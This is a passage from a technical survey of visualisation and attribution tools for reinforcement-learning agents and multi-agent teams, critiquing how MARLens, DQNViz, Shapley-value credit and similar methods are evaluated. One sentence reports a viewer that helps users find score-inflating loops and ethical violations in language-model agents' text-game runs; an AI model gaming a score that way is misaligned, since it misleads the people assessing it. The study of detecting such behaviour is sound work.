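DQNViz has four linked views of increasing detail, which show statistics for the whole training run, a single epoch of 25,000 steps, the paddle's movements, and short segments. Its most reusable idea is to search behaviour as text. Wang and colleagues write each action as a digit, with 0 for staying, 1 for firing, 2 for right and 3 for left, and search the resulting string with regular expressions. The pattern `(20*30*){5,}` finds every place where the paddle went right and then left at least five times in a row, with any number of pauses between moves. Each match links to a video. Searching the rewards in the same way finds runs of hits on top-row bricks, which typically happen when the ball has got above the wall.

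The method needs a short list of distinct actions, and *ReLVis* (Saldanha et al., 2019) criticises DQNViz for being restricted to one environment with a small set of actions. Robot 3 has six actions, so the method would work well for it. If `w` stands for waiting and `s` for a step, the regular expression `w{8,}s` finds every run of eight or more waits in a row that ended in a move.

### Watching memory

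Unlike a Breakout agent that receives the last few screens, the agent in *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) needs memory. It moves through a 3D maze in the game simulator ViZDoom, sees only what is in front of it, and must collect four items in a fixed order. It dies if it picks one up out of order. Its network keeps a memory of 128 numbers between −1 and 1, and computes each new memory from the previous one and the current image. The image affects the action only through this memory.

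DRLViz draws the memory as a heat map, with one column for each step and one row for each of the 128 numbers. An analyst can sort and filter the rows, select steps such as those when the red armour was in view, and look for rows that change at those steps. The analyst could also mark the steps after robot 3 met robot 1 and look for a row that stays changed until robot 3 moves.

Such a row would be worth investigating. Jaunet and colleagues treat values near zero as low activity and argue that strong activation is unlikely in features that the network doesn't use. This rule of thumb is reasonable but can fail. A row that stays at 0.9 all episode looks active but doesn't distinguish one moment from another. A row that drops to zero whenever an item appears looks inactive, even though the drop marks the item's presence. A row may also track the meeting closely without affecting the agent's action.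 Partly for this reason, the tool in *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) goes further. It ranks memory cells by several measures and lets the user perturb the agent's input or memory to study what the cells have captured.

### Asking why, why not and when

Mishra and colleagues built PolicyExplainer for people who don't work on reinforcement learning. It shows the usual summary plots and also lets a user click on an action and ask one of three questions. The answers come from a decision tree that imitates the policy.

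- *Why this action?* The tool displays the tests on the tree's path for that state.
- *Why not another action?* It finds the most similar state in which the agent does take the other action, and sets the two rules side by side.
- *When does the agent do this?* It gives the rules for the three branches that cover the most states with that action.

The best example is a robot that collects two boxes. It can carry both, but it walks past the second box while holding the first. The user asks the tool when the robot picks up a box, and the tool answers that it does so only when it is carrying nothing. The user now knows exactly when the robot picks up boxes, and the scenario treats this as understanding why it left the second one. But the answer doesn't explain why training produced a robot that never carries two boxes, or what in its value estimates keeps it from doing so.

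Mishra and colleagues tested the tree on the same states they built it from, where it reproduced at least 99 per cent of the policy's choices. These were all the possible states in the box and taxi tasks, but only 568 states selected from a continuous range in the third task, choosing HIV drugs. The "why not" answer also depends on how one measures similarity. Mishra and colleagues use ordinary distance between lists of features, so switching one feature from metres to centimetres could change which state is nearest.

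Ten computer science students rated these displays far easier to understand than text explanations, and all ten preferred the displays. Some gave up on the text. The students judged for themselves when they had understood, and no task tested whether they could predict the agent's next action, so the ratings don't show whether they understood the displays or only felt that they did.

### Writing down what should happen first

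People who explore an agent's behaviour freely tend to find what they were looking for. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues adapt after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s to review human decisions. The steps have a fixed order. The reviewer writes down what should happen, then watches the replay and writes down what did happen, and only then asks why. Because the prediction is written down, the reviewer can't easily change it unnoticed after the replay.

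In a game built on StarCraft II, two players buy troops for an upper and a lower lane at up to 40 decision points. A reviewer examines an agent's play at three levels. The reviewer first scans the whole game for decisions worth examining, then predicts what the agent will do at one of them and watches it play out, and finally opens the agent's look-ahead tree, which contains the futures it computed for each option.

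In their worked scenario, which isn't a user study, the reviewer sees the agent's base in the lower lane start to collapse at decision 13. Two decisions earlier, the opponent had bought nine marines there, whereas the agent had predicted a single unit of another type. She notes that the agent should respond in the lower lane, but it buys in the upper one. Later she finds two purchases that differ by only one marine but have predicted chances of winning of 98.7 and 0.5 per cent, and she attributes the gap to the network that predicts the next state.

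The discrepancy is real and worth reporting, but her diagnosis is premature, because the fault could be in the separate network that turns predicted states into chances of winning. If the two predicted states in the tree are almost the same, the fault is in the evaluation. If they differ greatly, it is in the prediction.

The procedure takes a few minutes for robot 3. Before replaying step nine, the inspector writes "the pile is clear, so it should step forward". If robot 3 waits instead, the note shows that the inspector had assumed it knew the pile was clear.

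### Tools since 2025

All ten works that Saulières lists under visual analysis date from 2016 to 2022. Much of the newer work is on agents built on language models, whose runs are long and mostly text. The viewer in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) draws an agent's path through a text game as a chain of nodes and highlights ethical violations. It helps users find loops that inflate the score, and scenes where every available option was a violation, so the agent's choice is not evidence of its preference. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turns the logs of programming agents into graphs that users can search, filter and compare between successful and failed runs. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lays out a research agent's run as a tree of directions it pursued, deferred or ruled out, with the rationale for each. *UNIPO* (2026) explains the algorithms that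 fine-tune language models, not the behaviour of any agent.

The inspector still starts with an overview, then filters, then examines a single step. The main difference is that these agents' logs include written reasons. Robot 3's log has none, so its inspector has only numbers and actions to work from.

### From a pattern to a cause

A plot can show a regularity in the recorded episodes and exceptions to it, but people easily read a cause into it. *RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) presents a tool that plots states, actions, network gradients and rewards over the course of training. In its example, an agent was learning to balance a pole on a cart. From episode 650 the agent's action probabilities became less decisive, and its policy changed more from one update to the next. In episodes 666 to 672 the gradients, which determine the corrections to the weights, fell almost to zero.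 Kalra and colleagues conclude that the vanishing gradients caused the drop in performance. But the policy had become less stable 16 episodes before the gradients vanished, and tiny gradients should make a policy change less. The plots revealed a fault in training that the reward curve alone might have hidden, but something other than the vanishing gradients probably started it.

Wang and colleagues handled a similar suspicion better, by testing it with new training runs. Their displays suggested that random actions helped when the Breakout paddle was stuck in a repeating loop and did harm when they interrupted a long move towards the ball. So they changed the training to take a random action only when a pattern search detected a loop. Total reward over 25,000 steps, averaged across ten runs, was 4,899 with this rule, against 4,199 with random actions at 5 per cent of steps. A 2 per cent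 rate gave almost the same number of random actions as the new rule (492 against 503) but a reward of only 3,781. The timing of the random actions therefore mattered, which plots of the original runs could not have shown.

Robot 3's inspector has the same problem. Suppose the search for `w{8,}s` shows that the robot nearly always waits eight steps at the corner and then moves, and that the pile is nearly always clear by then. The recordings can show whether it waits for the others to clear the pile or just waits eight steps only if they include episodes in which the team cleared the pile late. If there are none, the inspector has to stage one by holding robot 2 back until step fifteen, and watch what robot 3 does at step nine.

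## Visual analytics for several agents at once

A replay of the rescue shows all three robots, but a viewer can follow only one closely. Someone watching robot 3 wait at the corner will miss robot 2 reaching the pile, and has to replay the episode for each robot and then piece together what happened. *A Visual Analytics System to Understand Behaviors of Multi Agents* (Lee, Rhee and Shin, 2024) describes two problems with replay. A replay takes as long as the episode, so comparing many teams is slow. And because all the agents act at once, it is hard to tell what each one is doing and how it affects the others.

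Even a patient viewer cannot always tell from a replay whether one robot influenced another. Suppose robot 1 lifts one step after robot 2 arrives. The replay looks the same whether robot 1 responded to the arrival or would have lifted at that step anyway. The number of possible influences to check also grows faster than the team. Three robots have six possible directions of influence, since each can affect two others, but twenty robots have 380. Some effects also appear later and in a different place. If robot 1 sets off late, robot 3 may wait longer at a corner that robot 1 never visits.

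Displays of agent teams put the agents' records side by side, reduce each agent's behaviour to a point or a strip, or draw lines between agents to show influence. The lines are the hardest to interpret because a reader has to know which network they describe.

### Four traffic signals

*MARLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a display for traffic signals that learn together. Four signals, called A0, A1, B0 and B1, each control one intersection of a two-by-two street grid. Every ten seconds, each signal gives a green light to either north–south or west–east traffic. If it switches, all its lights stay red for the first three seconds so that the intersection can clear. Cars only drive straight.

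The reward for signal $i$ is

$$\text{Reward}_i = -(\omega_{\text{queue}}\,\text{Queue}_i + \omega_{\text{phase}}\,\delta_i),$$

where $\text{Queue}_i$ is the total queue on the roads that lead into the intersection, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if the signal has just switched and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues set the weights to 1 and 2. With seven cars queueing, a signal that keeps its green light scores −7, and one that switches scores −9. A switch therefore costs as much as two queueing cars.

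They trained the signals with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), a method of centralised training with decentralised execution that gives each signal its own actor and critic. Each critic takes in the observations of all four signals and the probabilities that all four actors assign to their actions.

An episode simulates 1,600 seconds of traffic in four stages of 400 seconds. In the first stage, 1,800 vehicles an hour travel west–east and none travel north–south. The second stage swaps these flows. In the third, 1,800 vehicles an hour travel west–east and 600 travel north–south, and the fourth swaps those flows. Training took about 50 episodes, or more than 22 hours of simulated traffic.

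After each episode, Zhang and colleagues checked for overfitting by testing the signals on the same traffic they were trained on. This test can't detect overfitting, because signals overfitted to that traffic would also pass. The display therefore shows how the policies behave only under this traffic pattern.

### From the whole training run to one decision

The user starts with a table of training episodes that shows each episode's speed loss, queue length, reward and average travel time as bars. The user can sort the table by any of these measures to find an unusual episode quickly.

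A t-SNE map shows each time step of the chosen episode as a point, based on the number of cars on each road. When the user draws a loop around some points, a street plan beside the map shows the traffic and the policies at those time steps. Roads with more cars are a darker green, and four sectors at each intersection show the probability of a green light in each direction.

The next view shows the four signals separately. Its left half is a ring with one arc for each signal. The ring encloses projections of each signal's situations and lines that show influence between signals. Bars around the outside show Shapley values for the networks' inputs, computed with SHAP. The right half has four stacked timelines, one for each signal, which show its green phases as coloured bands and a measure such as reward as a curve.

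Two more views help the user examine a single moment. The first shows two surrogate trees for each signal, one for its critic and one for its actor. The second replays the simulation from the selected step.

The aligned timelines are the easiest part to reuse. For the rescue team, an inspector would need three strips, one per robot, coloured by whether the robot is waiting, moving or using its tool. Twenty episodes printed this way would show, without any projection or Shapley value, whether robot 3 moves a fixed number of steps after the lift or at the same step in every episode.

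### What the experts found

Six experts helped Zhang and colleagues decide what the system should do. The same six then tried it for about an hour each, and the case studies come from three of them.

A professor with more than ten years' experience in the field compared the first training episode with the last. In the first, all the signals gave both directions nearly the same probability of a green light, even while traffic flowed only west–east. By the last episode, the green lights followed the traffic. In the final stage, signal A1 kept north–south traffic moving until a queue had built up on the west–east roads, and then let that queue through.

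He also looked at A1's situations in that stage and found two clusters, one with west–east green lights and one with north–south. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the records that MARLens projects include the signal's action, its reward and the time step as well as the traffic. Situations with different actions will tend to separate because the action helps determine their positions. Similarly, another expert found four clusters for each signal and noticed that the situations within a cluster came from similar times, but the time step also helps determine their positions. To learn whether the traffic alone separates the two actions, one would leave the action out of the projection and use it only for colour.

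A third expert used the timelines and the table of measures to find something more useful. Episode 17 had the lowest speed loss of the whole training run but not the best reward. Signals A1 and B1 had given west–east traffic a green light for the entire episode. North–south traffic backed up until cars stood inside the intersections, where they also blocked some of the west–east traffic. The expert attributed the network's low average speed loss to the west–east cars, most of which had lost no speed for most of the episode. Zhang and colleagues give no formula for the measure, so it is unclear how it counts stopped cars and how the average stayed so low with so many of them. Someone who chose the best episode by speed loss would have picked a policy that never let north–south traffic through at A1 and B1.

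Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, argue that returns alone can also hide how agents behave. An easy precaution is to rank the episodes by each measure and inspect the ones whose ranks differ most. Episode 17 would be near the top of that list.

### The cars that one signal ignored

The same expert found another fault in the test episode. While all new traffic was travelling north–south, he saw a few cars on a west–east road. He assumed they were left over from earlier traffic and would soon leave, but when he checked the intersections one by one, he found them stuck at B1.

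Two roads bring west–east traffic to B1, one from A1 and one from outside the grid. The cars were waiting on the road from A1. At one point when B1 changed its signal, the tree that imitates its actor tested only the other road, which was empty. The critic's tree did not test the road from A1 either, and the critic gave B1's action a high value. The expert concluded that a signal responds mainly to the main flow and may fail to respond to cars elsewhere.

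The actor chooses the signal's actions, so this explanation concerns the right network. But the actor may use the road that the tree leaves out. The two roads probably filled and emptied together for much of training, because both carry west–east traffic. A tree could then imitate the actor well by testing only one of them, even if the actor used both. The inspector can check this by taking B1's observation at that step, adding cars to the road from A1, and seeing whether the actor's probabilities change. If they do, the actor didn't ignore the road, and the inspector has to look for another reason why a few cars were not enough to get a green light.

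One possible cause is the reward, which counts queueing cars at each step, so a car that has waited five minutes adds no more to the penalty at that step than one that has just stopped. The expert recommended including waiting time in the reward or limiting how long a phase can last. A limit would release the cars whichever explanation is correct, but a new reward would help only if the actor learned to use the information about that road.

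### Which network the influence diagram describes

In the ring, a line from one signal to another means that some of the first signal's features affect the second signal's decisions. The line's width shows the number of these features, regardless of how strong their effects are. Five features with tiny effects make a wider line than one feature with a large effect, so the bars with the Shapley values are a better guide to strength.

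A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether the diagram's lines come from the actors or the critics. They write only that they applied SHAP to the neural networks of each signal. Their description of the networks strongly suggests the critics. A0's actor takes in only local observations, whereas its critic also takes in A1's action probabilities and the queues on roads that lead into A1. A line from A1 to A0 that counts such features can only describe A0's critic.

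Episode 17 is further evidence for this. A1 gave the green light to west–east traffic throughout, yet the input with the highest Shapley value was the queue on one of its north–south roads. If an actor makes the same choice whatever the queue, the queue explains little of its output. A critic's output would depend strongly on that queue, because its growth was greatly reducing the reward. The expert also attributed the high Shapley value to the fall in reward.

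A line could still come from an actor, but only if the diagram assigned a road to the intersection it leaves. A0's actor observes the road from A1 to A0, so if that road were assigned to A1, the line would show that A0 responds to cars arriving from A1. Elsewhere in the case studies, though, Zhang and colleagues treat a road as belonging to the signal it leads into.

This matters for the main explanation in the second case study. Another professor examined A0 at second 1,000 of the test episode, when two of its roads, one for each direction, had similar numbers of cars. The line from A1 to A0 was the widest, so she turned to the tree for A0's critic. The tree tested A1's probability of a west–east green light and the cars on A1's west–east roads. She concluded that A0 chose west–east because staying with north–south might have disrupted A1's traffic. More generally, she thought that when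 a signal's own queues are similar, the critic helps it decide. She also remarked that "agents tend to observe each other's actions".

A0's actor made that choice without input from its critic and without information about A1's signal. Given the same local observation, it would have produced the same probabilities if A1 had been showing the opposite light. The queues were also similar rather than identical, and a small difference between them may have been enough to affect the actor's choice.

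Her explanation could still be true of training. The critic's ratings shaped A0's actor over about 50 episodes, and the actor may have learned to favour west–east in near ties because this usually gave good results given what A1 was doing. That would not mean A0 took A1 into account at second 1,000.

Even in training, A0 may have been minimising its own queue rather than sparing A1. By the formula, A0's reward depends only on the queues at A0, so congestion at A1 does not directly lower it. A1's signal still helps A0's critic predict those queues. While A1 shows green to west–east traffic, it holds back north–south cars that would otherwise drive on to A0, so A0's north–south queue is likely to be shorter. Either aim could therefore produce the same diagram. However, Zhang and colleagues also write that the reward includes the queue of the entire network, which the formula does not show.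 If the reward does include it, sparing A1 would raise A0's reward.

An inspector could test these possibilities in three steps:

1. Hold A0's observation fixed and change A1's signal. If A0's probabilities change, its actor has more inputs than the paper describes.
2. Collect many moments when A0's queues are nearly equal, and compare its choices when A1 shows west–east with its choices when A1 shows north–south. Any difference must come from something in A0's own observation that goes along with A1's signal.
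3. Train the team again with critics that do not receive the other signals' actions. If A0 then settles near ties differently, over several training runs, the information about A1 helped to form that habit.

It is safer to draw one influence diagram for the actors and another for the critics. MARLens already separates the two in its trees.

### What the students' ratings measured

Zhang and colleagues also ran a user study with traffic engineering students. They report 12 participants in one place and 10 in another. Ten is more likely, because the breakdowns by sex (three women and seven men) and by degree (nine master's students and one doctoral student) both add up to 10.

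After a 20-minute demonstration, the students did three tasks. They described how training had progressed, explored the last episode and the relationships between the signals, and explained the model's decision in a situation they chose. They then rated statements about the system from 1 to 7, and every statement averaged above 5.7.

Those ratings are evidence that the students liked the system and felt able to use it. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the students' explanations were correct, and no group did the same tasks with ordinary charts. The researchers could easily have tested the explanations by asking each student to predict what a signal would do if one queue doubled or a neighbour switched, and then running the simulation. A student who wrongly believed that A0 watches A1's signal would have got the question about the neighbour wrong.

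### Comparing hundreds of agents by what they do

MARLViz, a system by Lee and colleagues, summarises each agent's behaviour so that a user can compare agents from many different runs at once. It does not show a network's inputs or decisions.

The demonstration of MARLViz used the game snake, with 216 agents from 72 scenarios that differed in game mode, number of agents and the rewards for time and death. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, turns each agent's sequence of actions into a short list of numbers. MARLViz projects these lists onto a plane, with one point for each agent. When the user selects a group of points, other views show those agents' settings, how often they turned or went straight, and what rewards they earned.

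The selected groups came mostly from particular settings, and Lee and colleagues conclude that settings and behaviour are strongly correlated, but they report no measure of the correlation. Snakes in the same scenario also share their settings and their game, so the number of independent cases is closer to 72 than to 216.

Two patterns stood out. Some snakes mostly went straight, earned much of their reward from fruit and used a large part of the board. Others turned more, ate less, kept to a smaller area and earned more from the reward for time. The difference in time reward is hard to interpret because the reward per step was one of the settings, so a snake could earn more either by surviving longer or because its scenario gave more for each step.

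The "Interaction View" contains a heat map of where each snake went and a chart of rewards over time. The heat map doesn't show when the snakes were there, so two snakes that visited the same square a minute apart look as though they met. For the rescue team, such a map would show that robots 1 and 2 both spent time at the pile but not whether they were there together, which is what matters for lifting it. Lee and colleagues demonstrate the system with their own example and report no user study.

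Researchers can also compare behaviour by deciding beforehand what to count. *Visualizing the Evolution of Multi-agent Game-playing Behaviors* (2022) follows a team that learns Pommerman, a game in which players lay bombs. At regular intervals during training, the team played against another strong team, and the researchers counted 13 kinds of behaviour across 600 matches. Counts of named behaviours are easier to interpret than positions on a projected map, and they can show the order in which skills appeared. But they leave out any habit that isn't on the list. An inspector of the rescue team could count "both robots at the pile", "lift alone" and "robot 3 moves before the pile is clear" in saved copies of the policies, and use an unlabelled map to look for anything the list misses.

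### Coordination inside the networks

*MIXTAPE* is a platform for training teams of agents, analysing them and replaying their episodes, with StarCraft II as its main example. The interface can show two episodes side by side. The software company Kitware developed the platform with Penn State University under a US Army research programme and has released its core components as open source.

One of its charts splits the reward agents earn into parts over the course of an episode. Kitware suggests that, in a scenario with both combat and navigation goals, the chart will show when agents prioritize reaching an objective over fighting. A rise in the navigation part means that they made progress towards the objective, but it is a sign of priority only if they could have fought at that moment, which users can check in the replay.

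MIXTAPE also represents policies as state machines, diagrams of a few named states and the moves between them. For the rescue team, the states might be "searching", "waiting at the pile" and "lifting". Kitware found these diagrams particularly useful for understanding failures and spotting agents that departed from the expected pattern.

The most ambitious function analyses the agents' internal activations to find when they synchronise their decision-making. Kitware adapted it from research on the joint brain states of two coordinating partners and extended it to larger teams. However, activations can also change together for simpler reasons. If robots 1 and 2 share one set of weights and both stand next to the same pile, their networks process similar inputs in the same way, so their activations will be similar even if neither robot responds to the other. A user can check for this by comparing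 robot 1's activations with those of robot 2 from a different episode with the same layout. If they match as well as activations from the same episode do, the common situation explains the similarity.

These are the developer's descriptions. Kitware plans controlled user studies of MIXTAPE but reports no results in its announcement, so prospective users would still have to test whether the clusters help anyone predict what a team will do.

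### When every flight is an agent

Tools for teams of agents that preceded MARLens include MADDPGViz (Shi and colleagues, 2023) and an air traffic system for Spanish airspace, presented in *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings* (Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). Zhang and colleagues describe MADDPGViz as a display for analysing how agents train in a two-dimensional world where they communicate. They say that both works mainly show training data and lack a deeper analysis of decisions. This is unfair to the air traffic system, which explains the decisions of individual flights.

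Each flight is an agent, and there were between 6,581 and 6,773 flights on each of the three main test days. The airspace consists of sectors, and a sector becomes a "hotspot" when demand exceeds 110 per cent of its capacity. The simulation is run before the day of operation, and at each step a flight adds between 0 and 10 minutes to its delay on the ground. On 8 July 2019, the trained agents reduced the number of hotspots from 79 to 4.6 on average, but on 5 July they reduced it only from 100 to 38.4.

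The display starts with sectors because nearly seven thousand timelines would be too many to read. A table has a column for each sector and a row for each hour. Bars show how many flights enter, and a red line marks the capacity wherever demand exceeds it. The user can then open one sector to see the sectors that feed into it, shown above, and the sectors it feeds into, shown below. The last step is to look at individual flights. In the example, flight IBE3340 received a total delay of 100 minutes in 23 separate additions.

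For every addition, the user can see a list of conditions from a surrogate tree. Depending on the day, these trees agreed with the network on 89.5 to 97.6 per cent of choices. A condition might concern the number of hotspots on the flight's route, the time of the first one, the delay so far or the minutes spent in a sector. The conditions reflect other flights only indirectly, as crowding.

That omission matters most in the cases that operators found hardest to understand, where a flight was delayed although its original route crossed no hotspot. Delays to other flights had moved the crowding into its path. The list of conditions can include the new hotspot, which fully accounts for what the flight's policy responded to, but not the flights whose delays created it, which an operator would ask about. To find those flights, the operator has to go back through earlier steps of the solution and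 compare them.

Kravaris and colleagues tried the system with air traffic staff for three days. The operators explored the detailed explanations with interest while learning the tools, but consulted them much less during realistic exercises. They returned to the explanations when a solution was complicated and covered a wider area than they usually manage. Accepting only some of the proposed delays did not always work, because the delays depended on one another.

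Valle, Lema and colleagues, in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, report trials of the same system. The staff found the display helpful for keeping track of the situation, but it gave them too much information, and the explanations were sometimes hard to reach. They wanted to see the effects on each sector instead of each flight, with totals such as the number of flights affected. They also said they already trust an automatic system for assigning delays that they can't inspect, because it resolves the problem. Their acceptance of a tool is therefore poor evidence that they understand it.

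### What becomes harder as the team grows

The systems differ so much in scale and purpose that none of the evaluations shows one to be better than another.

| System | Agents in the demonstration | Material it needs | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARLens, by Zhang and colleagues | 4 traffic signals | Inputs and outputs of actors and critics, logs, a simulator | Case studies and interviews with six experts who helped to specify it; ratings by students |
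| MARLViz, by Lee and colleagues | 216 snakes in 72 scenarios | Actions, events, rewards, paths and settings | The developers' own example |
| The air traffic system of Kravaris and colleagues | About 6,600 to 6,800 flights | Flight plans, sector capacities, the network's values, surrogate trees | Agreement of the trees with the network; a three-day trial with operators |
| MIXTAPE, by Kitware | StarCraft II teams | Rewards in parts, activations, replays | Developer's description |

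Zhang and colleagues think their design can handle more signals to some extent. The timelines would probably scale best, since each new signal adds one strip. The ring would not scale well, because four signals have up to 12 directed lines between them, while the 50 signals of a modest district have up to 2,450. MARLens already hides most of the lines when the user points at one signal, which keeps the picture legible, but the user has to know which signal to point at. Each added signal also brings two more trees and gives every critic more inputs, because each critic takes in the observations and action probabilities of all the other signals.

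In the air traffic trials that Valle and colleagues describe, each step covered ten minutes, so a day had 144 steps. With 6,676 flights, that allows up to about 960,000 decisions, each explained by its own list of conditions. Kravaris and colleagues conclude that people find it very difficult to fully understand the explanations at this scale, and want to combine the explanations into larger units.

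Grouping agents by place or role is sensible, but group averages hide the exceptions that an inspector most needs to find. In the four-signal network, the few cars stuck at B1 would hardly change the average queue. The expert found them by looking at each intersection in turn, which would be impractical with four hundred intersections. Ranking the signals by their longest single wait would have put B1 near the top. For a large team of rescue robots, the equivalent would be to rank the piles by the longest wait of any robot there, with a link to the replay.

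## Measuring each agent's contribution and influence

A timeline of the rescue shows that robots 1 and 2 lifted together and that robot 3 treated the victim, but not how much of the reward of 18 each robot accounts for. A developer may want this number to find a robot that adds nothing, or to decide which one needs a backup. The best-known way to calculate it comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

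### Dividing the reward for a rescue

The rule starts from the reward that every possible group would earn. In the rubble task, robots 1 and 2 earn 12 without robot 3, all three earn 18, and every other group earns 0. The robots then join the team one at a time, and the rule credits each one with the increase in reward when it joins. This credit depends on the order in which they join, so the rule averages each robot's credit over all six possible orders.

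| Order of joining | Robot 1 adds | Robot 2 adds | Robot 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **8** | **8** | **2** |

These averages are the robots' *Shapley values*. For agent $i$ in a team $N$ of $n$ agents, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr),$$

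where $v(S)$ is the reward of group $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ join before agent $i$ in a random order.

The shares add up to the team's reward. Agents that add the same amount to every group get equal shares, and an agent that never adds anything gets zero. If the reward has parts, you can divide each part separately and add the results. Here the 12 for clearing the pile divides into 6, 6 and 0. Treatment depends on all three robots, so the 6 for treating the victim divides into 2, 2 and 2. Robot 3 treats the victim alone but gets only a third of that reward, because the other two made the treatment possible.

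Robot 3's share of 2 does not show why it waited at the corner. A robot that always waits eight steps and one that waits until it has met robot 1 would both get 2, as long as both reach the victim. The shares also do not show how the team works together. Three robots that earned 8, 8 and 2 on separate jobs would have the same shares as this team, in which no robot can earn anything alone. Boggess and colleagues make the related objection that methods that compute contributions do not support cooperation between agents under decentralised policies.

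### What an absent robot does

Shapley's rule requires the rewards of smaller groups, which an inspector has to measure by running the team with members missing. Usually something must stand in for each missing agent. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) tried having the missing agent do nothing, act at random, or copy the actions of a randomly chosen agent still in the group. A simple hand-written rule or an early saved copy of the agent could also serve as a substitute policy.

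The choice of what replaces an absent robot can change the shares a great deal. The shares of 8, 8 and 2 assume that an absent robot does nothing. If a simple substitute takes robot 3's place and treats the victim in half of the episodes, robots 1 and 2 earn 15 without the real robot 3. The shares then become 8.5, 8.5 and 1, assuming all other groups still earn 0. If the substitute instead wanders at random and blocks the pile in half of the episodes, robots 1 and 2 earn only 6 without the real robot 3. The shares then become 7, 7 and 4, so robot 3's share is four times as large as with the first substitute, even though its policy is the same.

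Heuillet and colleagues found large differences in Harvest, a game in which six agents pick apples and must not strip the trees bare. On average, an agent's share differed by 73.1 reward units between doing nothing and copying another agent, and by 20.5 between copying and acting at random. The team earned about 450 in total, and five of the six agents contributed nearly all of it, so an equal share would be about 90 for each of those five.

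Heuillet and colleagues recommend stand-ins that do nothing as the most faithful option. They think moving stand-ins lowered the shares by losing reward when they hit the edge of the map and stripped trees. But exact Shapley values add up to the full team's reward minus the reward of a team made up only of stand-ins, so harmful stand-ins would raise the total. The shares more likely fell because the moving stand-ins also picked some apples. Doing nothing is still a sensible default, but an inspector should report the choice of stand-in next to the shares and preferably repeat the calculation with another.

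The effect of removing an agent can also be ambiguous when the agent has several jobs. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) studies a system that picks one of several language models of different sizes for each task, with the models also serving as a jury that scores the candidates. Removing a model meant removing it from the candidates, the jury and the shared memory. Without the memory, the largest model had the highest Shapley value in every type of task, even where the system selected smaller ones more often. The paper attributes this to the model's work on the jury, which the measurement would have missed if the model had been removed only from the candidates.

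### The cost of exact shares, and sampling

A team of $n$ agents has $2^n$ possible groups, counting the empty one, so three agents have 8 groups, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Outcomes in most environments depend partly on chance, so evaluating each group takes many episodes. At 1,000 episodes per group, twenty agents would need about a billion episodes.

Sampling avoids most of this. For each agent, Heuillet and colleagues draw a random group, run one episode with the agent and one without it, and average the difference over $M$ such pairs. This takes $2Mn$ episodes for $n$ agents, so the number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of agents, although they describe it as depending only on $M$. With five agents in Harvest, 1,000 pairs per agent took about ten hours on a six-core processor. Sampling saves little for small teams. With three agents, sampling 1,000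 pairs per agent takes 6,000 episodes, while running all eight groups 1,000 times each takes 8,000.

The estimate improves slowly with more samples. Robot 3 adds 6 in a third of the orders and nothing in the rest, so 100 sampled orders give its share of 2 a standard error of about 0.28, and 1,000 orders give about 0.09. To sample groups, an inspector should draw a random *order* and take the agents that come before robot 3. If every subset is equally likely instead, the three shares are 7.5, 7.5 and 1.5, which add up to only 16.5. Heuillet and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't specify which method it uses.

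### Do the shares find the useful agents?

Heuillet and colleagues first tested their Shapley value estimates on three predators chasing a faster prey. They trained five teams and used 1,000 samples for each. Even with equal speeds, some predators caught the prey more often than others, and the ranking by Shapley value matched the ranking by catches. In a second experiment they set the predators' speeds to 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, and the Shapley values again followed the catches. The estimates differed from the exact values by 5 per cent on average in the first experiment. In the second, they differed by 8 per cent for the two faster predators and 53 per cent for the slowest, whose exact value was so close to zero that even a small error was a large percentage of it.

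Checking whether Shapley values match the number of catches is a weak test, because they are most useful when that number is a poor measure of contribution. For example, one predator may never catch anything but drive the prey towards the others. An experiment with a predator known to do this would show whether its Shapley value reflects its contribution.

The evidence from Harvest is better because Heuillet and colleagues tested what the shares predicted. One of the six agents had a share near zero, and in replays it wandered around without picking apples. When they removed it from the map, the team's reward stayed at about 450 and the other five shares hardly changed. Without this test, the near-zero share would have been ambiguous, since an agent that helps some groups and hinders others can also average out at zero.

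A Shapley value is an average over many episodes, so it can't be used to explain a particular episode or justify a single action. Inspectors can use it to make a first ranking of the agents, but they still have to find out what the low-ranked ones are doing.

### Removing one action at a time

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, propose a much cheaper measure. At each step, their program copies the environment once for every agent. In each copy, one agent does nothing for that step while the others act as they chose to. The agent's importance is the average loss of immediate reward:

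$$\text{Importance}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(r^t - r^t_{-i}\bigr).$$

Computation time grows with the number of agents. In a foraging game with twenty agents, computing exact Shapley values for a single step took about two hours.

In the rubble task, the robots lose 12 if either robot 1 or robot 2 does nothing at the moment of lifting, and 6 if robot 3 does nothing when it should treat the victim. The differences over an episode are therefore 12, 12 and 6. Robot 3 counts for half as much as robot 1 here, compared with a quarter as much under Shapley's rule, because the measure doesn't count robots 1 and 2's role in making the treatment possible. The long walk to the pile scores zero because it earns nothing at the time. Robot 3's eight steps at the corner also always score zero, since replacing "wait" with "do nothing" changes nothing.

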